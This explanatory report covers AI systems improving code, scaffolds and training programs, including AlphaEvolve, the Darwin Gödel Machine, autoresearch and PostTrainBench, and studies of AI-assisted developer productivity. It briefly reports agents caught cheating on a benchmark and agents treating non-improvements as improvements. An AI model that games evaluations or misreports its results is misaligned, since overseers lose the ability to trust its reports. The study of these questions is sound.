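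Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that can rewrite hundreds of lines. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that turns any version of the program into one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a program from its database, together with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
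2. A Gemini model proposes specific replacements in the code. Most proposals come from a small, fast model and a few from a larger one.
3. The evaluation function runs the new program, starting with easy tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder and more expensive ones.
4. The program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a varied selection as well as the highest scorers.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, with the language model supplying the mutations and the evaluation function measuring fitness.

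Because the loop keeps partial successes, it can do far more than repeated sampling. In its best-known mathematical result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. To find the new method, AlphaEvolve first improved the program that searched for such methods, using 15 successive mutations. If each step had a 2% chance of success, completing 15 steps one at a time would take about 750 attempts, while the chance of getting all 15 right in a single attempt would be about 3 in 10²⁶. The 750-attempt estimate assumes that every step improves the score by itself, though the varied database makes this less necessary. When the team switched off the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse.

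Better models also made it practical to work on problems where each candidate takes longer to test. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, so it can use around 100 hours of computing to evaluate a single candidate. At that rate, 5,000 evaluations would take half a million hours, and a million would take 100 million. The comparison is rough because the two systems worked on different problems, but it shows why a search needs a model with better proposals when each test takes a lot of computing, while a poor model can succeed when each test takes little. In a separate experiment, AlphaEvolve did worse when it could use only the small model.

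Google has used several of the results in its own computing. One is a short formula that helps decide which machine in a data centre should run a job. AlphaEvolve developed it on a simulator with past workloads, and the team tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used. According to measurements made after Google introduced it, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a bad formula might waste capacity but couldn't assign a job to an unsuitable machine.

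The result closest to self-improvement is a speedup in training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve uses. Training consists largely of multiplying big matrices. The chip has to cut them into blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve used half of the shapes that occur in practice to search for a rule that chooses the block size, and the team kept the other half for the final check. With the new rule, the multiplication routine ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. These figures suggest that the routine accounts for only about 5% of training time. Novikov and colleagues say the search took days, compared with months of engineering by hand. Google DeepMind's public announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives weeks instead of months for the manual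 work.

Here, too, the search couldn't break the program, since changing the block size affects the speed of a multiplication but not its result. In another experiment, the edits could break the program. By editing compiler-generated code, AlphaEvolve sped up a language model's attention calculation, which relates each word to the others, by 32%. The evaluation compared every version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

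These are Google's measurements of its own product, although it had good reason to get them right before it changed its data centres. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that improvements take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. A year later, Google DeepMind's update on the project, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reported that the company regularly used the system to design its next AI chips and that Klarna, a payments company, had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) note in an update to their launch post that Google made AlphaEvolve generally available to business customers in July 2026. None of these results gives a hit rate, though the system is designed on the assumption that most proposals will fail.

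AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that someone has to be able to write the evaluation function. This is fairly easy when the goal is a faster routine, and much harder when the goal is a training method that makes a model more useful. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how, even in mathematics, experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not written down and adjusting the scores until the system produced valid solutions. The formula (g + t) / p leaves out this work, which is done once for each evaluation function rather than for each attempt. It adds little per improvement if the developer can use the same function for hundreds of them, but if the function serves for only one, the experts' months may cost far more than all the failed attempts together.

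## What happened when models were set to improve their own code or training?

AlphaEvolve improved a few of the routines that Google's models run on, but the gains took months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve. Other experiments get feedback sooner. In some, a model rewrites the scaffold it runs in, and in others it rewrites the code that trains a small language model and gets a result within minutes. A few of these experiments recorded how many changes the system tried and how many it kept. These counts are the closest there is to direct evidence of how often a model's changes must work for it to improve itself.

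### The Self-Taught Optimizer

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short program they called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the version with the highest score. The improver is itself code, so they could also run it on itself. They scored each new improver by the quality of the solutions it produced for a separate programming task. The language model and the scoring stayed the same throughout.

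The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label showing whether an unknown subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but a few labels are wrong. The program has to predict the true labels of new strings. With GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new puzzles rose over the first rounds of self-improvement. An improver from the fourth round of one run also beat the original improver on five tasks that were not used to develop it. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on an assignment problem.

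The average score fell with the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained 3% or more. GPT-3.5 could handle the puzzle itself, since it started with a higher score than GPT-4 (65% against 61%). Zelikman and colleagues found that its ideas were usually reasonable but that its code was too simple or wrong. One of its changes replaced random bits of text in a program, which did little damage to a short puzzle solution but ruined the much longer improver. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because most of its changes were trivial, such as better documentation.

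This difference in direction is the earliest evidence that self-improvement needs a minimum capability. But part of the decline comes from the loop's design. The Self-Taught Optimizer keeps only one improver, so a bad version produces the next one. A loop that could return to an earlier version would have limited the damage, though it would not have improved GPT-3.5's code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

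A later system keeps its old versions. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. They started with one simple coding agent that could run commands and edit files, and then repeated these steps 80 times:

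1. The system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
2. That agent goes through the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The resulting agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise the agent enters the archive, even if it is worse than its parent.
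4. Agents that do well take longer tests, of up to 200 tasks.

The agents' underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, stayed the same, as did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. Among other changes, the agents began to view and replace particular lines instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose among them.

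Of the 80 new agents, 41 (51.3%) could still edit code, so almost half of the changes broke the agent. The archive also accepted working agents that were worse than their parents, so the 51.3% doesn't measure how often a change improved the agent. Accepting these agents turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, and a loop that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

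Zhang and colleagues ran the same procedure on Polyglot, a benchmark with problems in several programming languages, and the result shows signs of overfitting. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used in the search, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller.

The gains also depended partly on the model. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best SWE-bench agent, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. But the best Polyglot agent, which was tested with OpenAI's o3-mini during development, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point. Some of its features may have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that the Claude models didn't have.

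### Autoresearch and the share of changes kept

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released autoresearch, in which an AI agent may change a small language model's design, training method and all its settings. The data and the length of each training run stay fixed, as does the measure of success, which is the model's prediction error on text held back from training. The agent keeps a change only if this error falls, and it runs about twelve experiments an hour on one chip, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

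Karpathy let the agent work for two days on nanochat, his small chatbot project. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reports, so it kept about 3% of its changes. It had worked on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy applied all 20 changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or by 11%, according to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026). In another run, on eight chips, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, or 11%, Garry's List reports.

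These runs are good evidence that a model doesn't need to write mostly correct code to speed up its own development. One agent discarded between 89% and 97% of its changes and still sped up a program that an expert had already tuned. Many of the discarded changes may have been correct, though, since code can be correct without improving the program.

The share of changes that really helped may be lower than the share that were kept, because some kept changes may have succeeded by chance. adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next, that Karpathy called such results fragile, and that the agent runs hundreds of experiments against the same held-back text. The test on the larger model partly addresses this problem, because it shows that the 20 changes helped as a group, but it does not show that each one did.

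Autoresearch at least uses a number to decide what to keep. An agent that interprets its own results can do much worse. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs from agents working on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible. Only 16% of the results that agents read as improvements had beaten the best result so far, yet later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements. Some of the other 84% may not be mistakes, because an agent may sometimes have meant "better than the original" and not "better than the best so far". In a set of chip-design tasks, 29% of the claimed improvements were real, and later experiments built on 52% of all those claimed.

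### Large gains on slow code, small gains on fast code

The biggest speed-up in any of these experiments comes from a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. Claude has to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible, by writing new versions and testing each one. The goal is fixed, and every version must pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

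Anthropic warns against reading the figure of 52 as a real-world training speed-up, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task, and it shows that newer models are much better at this kind of search. The improved program did not produce the next Claude, so the result doesn't show Claude speeding up its own development. Anthropic also doesn't report how many changes Claude tried, so the share that helped is unknown.

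On code that many people have already optimised, the gains are far smaller. METR (2026) reviewed the 77 records set in the main nanoGPT speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) describes one of them, in which an agent took eight iterations to cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, and reports gains of 0.9% and 1.3% from two earlier AI contributions. The fourth agent found a bug that people had missed for months: the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings.

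METR classed the ideas behind all four records as shallow or moderate, but added that recent human records look much the same. The list of records contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many attempts failed or how much computing they used.

AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, a gain similar in size to these records. A large AI company has strong reasons to optimise its training code before an agent works on it, so an agent there is probably more likely to find gains of a few percent than a factor of 52.

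### Is there a minimum capability?

The Self-Taught Optimizer compared only three models, too few to locate a boundary. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) covers many more. It gave each agent a small language model that had learned to predict text but had little or no training in answering questions. The agent had ten hours on one chip to raise the model's score on a particular test. It had to find its own data, choose a training method and write all the code. It could not train on the test questions or hand in a different model. The scores below are weighted averages over four small models and seven tests.

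| Who trained the small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| The companies that released them | 51.1% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1% |
| Agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Nobody (the models as supplied) | 7.5% |
| Agent using GLM-4.7 | 7.5% |
| Agent using Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.2% |

GLM-4.7, one of the weakest agents, had the same average score as the models it was given to improve on five of the seven tests. This suggests that it often delivered no usable model, although an agent caught cheating also received the original score. An agent must complete the whole process, from collecting data to saving a working model, before it can gain anything. Above that minimum, scores rise gradually.

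Even the best agent's result was modest. Putting a few worked examples into the prompt raised the untrained models' average to 18.1%, more than most agents achieved with ten hours of training. The agents did best on narrow goals. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions correctly, while Google's own general-purpose version scored 67%.

The minimum needed for self-improvement also depends on the scaffold. With the same weights, GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. It would therefore be misleading to describe the minimum as a property of the model alone or as a fixed percentage of correct code.

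Another experiment from spring 2026 shows a much sharper jump. Four coding agents each had three hours on a home computer to build a program that learns Connect Four by playing against itself, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master other board games. In these programs, a neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from them, and the results of the games train the network. The agents got a brief task description and had to write everything themselves. The researchers then entered the programs in a tournament that included a perfect player.

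The first player in Connect Four can beat even a perfect opponent, but only by never making a move that gives up the win. Programs built by Claude Opus 4.7 beat a perfect opponent in seven of eight trials when they moved first. Each of the other three agents, one of which used the previous version, Opus 4.6, succeeded in at most two of eight. In January, no leading agent could complete the task reliably. The researchers acknowledge that a Claude model helped write the instructions, which may have favoured Claude. The agents were also reproducing a well-known method, which is easier than finding a new one.

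Small gains in reliability at each step multiply over a long project, so they can produce a jump like this without a sudden change in the model. Autoresearch's setup does not inherently produce such a jump, because the agent starts from a working program that a single good change can improve. A model may therefore be able to improve an existing training program well before it can build one.

### Do the gains build on one another?

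None of these experiments changed the weights of the model that proposed the changes. The Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed only the scaffold, but they used the improved scaffold to make further improvements. In autoresearch, the speedrun, Anthropic's test, *PostTrainBench* and the Connect Four experiment, the agents' code trained a separate, much smaller model that took no part in further work.

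For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this feedback contributed by running the system with some of its parts switched off. The scores are those of the best agent on the tasks used in the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
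| Every change starts from the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Every change starts from the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so the improved agents never used their new abilities to modify themselves. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, so ordinary generate-and-test accounts for most of the 30-point gain. Letting the agents modify themselves added the other 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%, a direct sign that the agents had become better at changing their own code. But self-modification barely helped without the archive. A system that always continued from its latest version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

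The comparison is rough because a SWE-bench run takes about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. The version with a fixed modifier soon levelled off, while the full system was still improving late in its 80 iterations. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving in a longer run, and note that the frozen model limits what the system can achieve.

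Later systems have tried to improve on the same idea. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole family lines of agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents makes both the agents and the procedure for modifying them editable.

Changes to training code have also produced repeated gains, but with outside help. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect let Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work on a version of the speedrun where the goal is to reach a set accuracy in as few training steps as possible. The agents could change the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the weights) and related settings, but not the network or the data, and they made about 10,000 training runs. Over three rounds, Claude Code's best result fell from 3,100 steps to 3,040 and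 then 2,930, and Codex ended at 2,950. The best human result was 2,990.

People overtook the agents between the second and third rounds, and the agents then built on the methods those people had published. Claude found one of the most useful methods only because the staff had restarted it, which made it look at the latest public submissions. The staff stepped in about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress. In a separate round, the agents had to propose new ideas, and none beat the baseline. The agents also tended to add changes without removing old ones. When Prime Intellect had Claude remove components and retune the rest, the result improved by about 20 steps, so some of the changes it had kept were making the result worse.

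In his second round with autoresearch, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun's public code. The agent cut nanochat's training time further, from 1.80 to 1.65 hours. Two of the useful changes altered the network's design.

Newer models can go further without such hints, at least on small problems. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra nine goals for improving a small training program, such as shrinking the model, using less memory or training faster, while keeping the model's accuracy above a fixed minimum. Each search could run up to 100 experiments, with at most ten minutes of training in each. Opus 5's fastest program reached the required accuracy in 210 seconds, compared with 600 for the original. An automatic search that used no language model and could only adjust preset settings reduced the time to 510 seconds.

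Some searches levelled off early, while others were still finding improvements near the end of their budget. One search could also build on the gains of another. After one search cut the model from 50 million weights to 14 million, a second reduced the computing needed per word fragment by another third without making the model larger. A different second search, which aimed to shorten training, made the model 25% larger.

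Chen and colleagues then trained six of the winning programs for an hour instead of ten minutes. At first, the six programs stayed well ahead of the original. One reached in 30 minutes an accuracy that took the original about 46. But by the end of the hour, all six had fallen behind. This was partly because training programs adjust the weights less and less as a run goes on, and the search had tuned this slowdown for short runs. As a result, two of the programs examined in detail had almost stopped learning within half an hour.

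The ideas behind the programs held up better under longer training than the programs themselves. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a catalogue of discoveries from all the searches and let it select, combine and rework them, with up to an hour of training. The resulting program's final prediction error was about 2% lower than the original's, with a model of the same size. The agent needed a new search, in which each test could take six times as long, to find a gain that survived longer training.

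## How often must AI code be right to save developers time?

In most of the experiments above, a program checked the changes, so a failed attempt wasted little except computation. When a person checks them, every attempt takes some of their time. How often the model must be right to save time depends on how long a check takes compared with doing the work by hand.

### The break-even success rate

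Suppose a task takes a developer H minutes by hand. With a model, she spends r minutes writing the prompt and reviewing the result. If the code is usable, she is finished. If not, she throws it away and does the task by hand after all. With a success rate of s, the task takes her r + (1 − s)H minutes on average, which is less than H only if

s > r / H.

If a task takes a developer an hour by hand, and prompting and review take 15 minutes, the model must be right 25% of the time to break even. A model that is right half the time would cut her average from 60 minutes to 45, even though she throws away half its work. If prompting and review take 50 minutes, the model must be right 83% of the time to break even, and a model that is always right would save her only ten minutes. This is the same calculation as (g + t) / V for generate-and-test, measured in the developer's minutes.

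The formula overstates the required success rate if she can repair the failed code. If a typical repair takes 20 minutes, the model saves time with the 15-minute review even if it never gets the code right the first time, because review and repair together take 35 minutes, well under 60. With the 50-minute review, the required success rate falls from 83% to 50%.

### Errors that slip through

The formula is too lenient if she misses errors. Say her review misses a share m of the failures, and each of these later costs D minutes to find and fix. The break-even condition becomes

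s > 1 − (H − r) / [(1 − m)H + mD].

Some invented figures for the one-hour task show how much this matters:

| Review | Prompting and review | Failures missed | Later cost of each | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, catches everything | 15 minutes | 0% | – | 25% |
| Slow, catches everything | 50 minutes | 0% | – | 83% |
| Quick, misses a few | 15 minutes | 10% | 20 hours | 74% |
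| Hasty | 8 minutes | 30% | 20 hours | 87% |

A missed error can easily set AI development back 20 hours. For instance, the resumed training run that silently went back to the start of its data might waste days of computing before anyone noticed. In the last row, the developer saves seven minutes per task by reviewing less, but the model then has to be right 87% of the time, instead of 74%, to save time overall.

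The table leaves out the time people lose to their own mistakes. If 2% of handwritten solutions contained an error that wasted 20 hours, a one-hour task would take 84 minutes on average, and the 74% in the third row would fall to 65%, still well above half. For work in which errors waste a lot of time and are hard to spot, "mostly correct" is therefore a reasonable requirement and may even be too low, as Branwen argued about maintenance.

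### Why faster coding speeds up a project less

Developers also spend time on things other than coding, such as working out what to build and discussing it with colleagues. Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up only one part of a job. If coding takes up a share c of development time and becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / [(1 − c) + c/k]

times as fast. If coding is 40% of the work, doubling its speed makes development 1.25 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it 1.56 times as fast. Infinitely fast coding gives 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The blogger Dubach (2026) puts the share of time spent writing code at 25–35%, which would lower this ceiling to between 1.33 and 1.54.

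The law treats the other 60% as fixed, but AI can lengthen or shorten it. If coding took no time but the extra review added 20 minutes to every 100 minutes of the old process, development would be only 1.25 times as fast. If the model also took over testing and documentation, the maximum possible speedup would increase.

### METR's two trials

The best-designed study of whether AI saves developers time is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested are so old. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When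 they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was available. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. After the study, the developers still believed AI had made them 20% faster.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. But a low acceptance rate doesn't explain the slowdown by itself. By the break-even formula, 44% would be enough if prompting and review took less than 44% of the time needed to write the same code by hand. That time was unusually short for these developers because they knew their projects so well, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they were more familiar with. The projects averaged over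 a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions, which the model often missed, so its output needed a lot of correction.

The developers could leave the AI off when they didn't expect it to help, so they must often have used it on tasks where it slowed them down. Becker and colleagues think over-optimism is a likely cause. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which would be a reason to use it even when it was slower, but the evidence on this was unclear. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising the result, which they say is consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

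METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which would have shown the largest savings. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some participants also ran several agents at once and worked on something else while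 they waited, which made the time they reported for a single task less reliable.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models make developers materially faster. That is plausible, since both estimates point to a speed-up and including the missing tasks would probably have increased them. However, METR also relies on participants' reports of their own speed, and in the first trial the developers' impressions were off by 39 percentage points.

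### A company that doubled its output

Another way to measure the effect is to count how much developers produce. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double developers' merged pull requests within a year. The company did not limit developers' use of commercial AI tools. By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

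AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with colleagues' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest came gradually as they used it more. The developers chose when to start and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods gave smaller estimates for the effect of starting to use AI, one of them not statistically significant.

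Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the company's target for pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The age of the code mattered more. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the result of METR's first trial, in which developers worked on old, large projects.

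Review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company responded mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
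| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

After the company set its target, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other pull requests of similar size by the same author.

The company cut r, the average review time in the break-even formula, by having people check less. This saves time overall only if missed errors take up less extra time than the shorter reviews save. So far, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones has not risen, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They note, however, that such measures miss many defects and are weak indicators of how hard the code will be to maintain. Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

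Reviews are also patchy in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review was much more common in another large set of merged pull requests. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of those without traceable AI use, and the rate for those with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused most of it. But reviewers wrote fewer comments per line than before on both kinds of code.

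### Much more code, slightly more software

A merged pull request is only a step towards finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They added up the effects of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

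| What they counted | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = without AI) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Some of the increase in lines may simply be wordier code, but that can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at the later stages. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. They estimated the model's two parameters from the results for autocomplete, which directly speeds up only the writing of code. With these values, if the output of one stage rises by a factor G and human effort at the next stage stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by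 a factor of

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

This can't exceed about 1.59, however large G becomes. There are five such steps from lines of code to releases, and applying the formula five times raises releases by only about 9%, even with unlimited code. The measured effect of autocomplete was 10%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised releases by 20%, which fits the idea that they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

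The 9% limit is stricter than Amdahl's law because developers in the model can't use the time they save on coding for the later stages. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and it is better suited to explaining the pattern than to forecasting. Counting releases is also an imperfect measure, since a release with twice as many new features still counts as one.

Developers may also start using a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two tools that don't use AI. Commits showed no lasting change after developers adopted one and rose by 23% after they adopted the other, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer. Timing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

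The extra software has also attracted few extra users. Apple's App Store gained roughly 100,000 new apps in April 2026, up from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises companies to move resources to the end of the process, where people merge, release and maintain the software.

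The two studies of output differ on why the gains grow over time. In He and colleagues' study, the gains grew as developers used AI more, but the models improved over the same months and the study could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues found that gains among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks levelled off for months, then rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that better models were the main cause. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, showed no such rise.

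### How far this applies to AI companies

None of these studies covered a company that builds leading AI models. The company that He and colleagues studied is the closest comparison, because its staff had unlimited use of strong tools. Even there, human review became a bottleneck within months. Experienced engineers at an AI company, who work on large systems they know well, also resemble the developers who gained least. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers and by 217% among the least active.

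Other parts of AI development look more favourable to imperfect code. Researchers write many short programs for use in a single experiment, where untidy code does little harm and nobody has to maintain it. When the aim is to make a routine faster, developers can do most of the checking by measuring its speed. An AI company can also benefit from a better training program without finding customers for it, so the lack of new app users is weak evidence about AI companies.

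The studies can't show how much faster the models improve. They measured minutes per task, pull requests and releases, but an AI company could halve the time per task or double its pull requests and releases without getting a better model twice as soon. The most recent data on developers' output are from April 2026, before several stronger models came out. Surveys of AI companies' staff are more direct, but METR's first trial gives reason to be cautious about self-reported gains, such as those of Anthropic's employees.

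## Has AI development sped up as AI came to write most of the code?

At Anthropic, it probably has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. AI began writing more than half of Anthropic's code at some point between February 2025 and May 2026, so the timing roughly fits the idea that a model speeds up its own development once it writes most of the code. But the timing also fits other explanations, and Epoch AI's public index of model capabilities shows no similar change over the same period. The last clear change of pace on that index came in 2024, when people still wrote most of the code at both Anthropic and Google.

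### When did AI pass one half?

If it mattered in itself that AI wrote more than half of a company's code, the company's progress should change pace around when that happened. But that date depends on what the company counts.

Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of its new code, and it has since reported 50% and then 75%. Anthropic's share rose faster, from low single digits before it released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Its leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative because it can't trace every line Claude wrote, and because some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools, not people.

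The model's success rate matters more for an argument about correctness. Anthropic counts a Claude Code session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months to reach 76% in May 2026, passing 50% along the way. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the problem. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days.

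A Claude model classifies sessions as successes or failures, so the 76% success rate depends on one model's assessment of another. The rate can also change because staff give the model different work. The uneven success rates of OpenAI's agents suggest that models pass a 50% success rate at different times on different kinds of work.

### What Anthropic's own figures show

Several of Anthropic's other internal figures also rose steeply:

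| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | 1 (2024) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Staff's estimate of their output with AI (without AI = 1) | 4 (March 2026) | about 12 (October 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The amount of code per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic links both increases to what Claude could do, not to Claude writing a particular share of the code.

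Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. In Demirer and colleagues' study, lines of code rose far more than finished releases did. Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many believe it was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

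The line count may still be informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues from it that each researcher's total output more than doubled (a "researcher uplift" of more than 2). He assumes that the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. In a common economic model, for example, if coding makes up a third of the work and the other work stays the same, output rises by the cube root of the increase in code, so eight times as much code doubles output. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would increase only fourfold, and output would rise by a factor of about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

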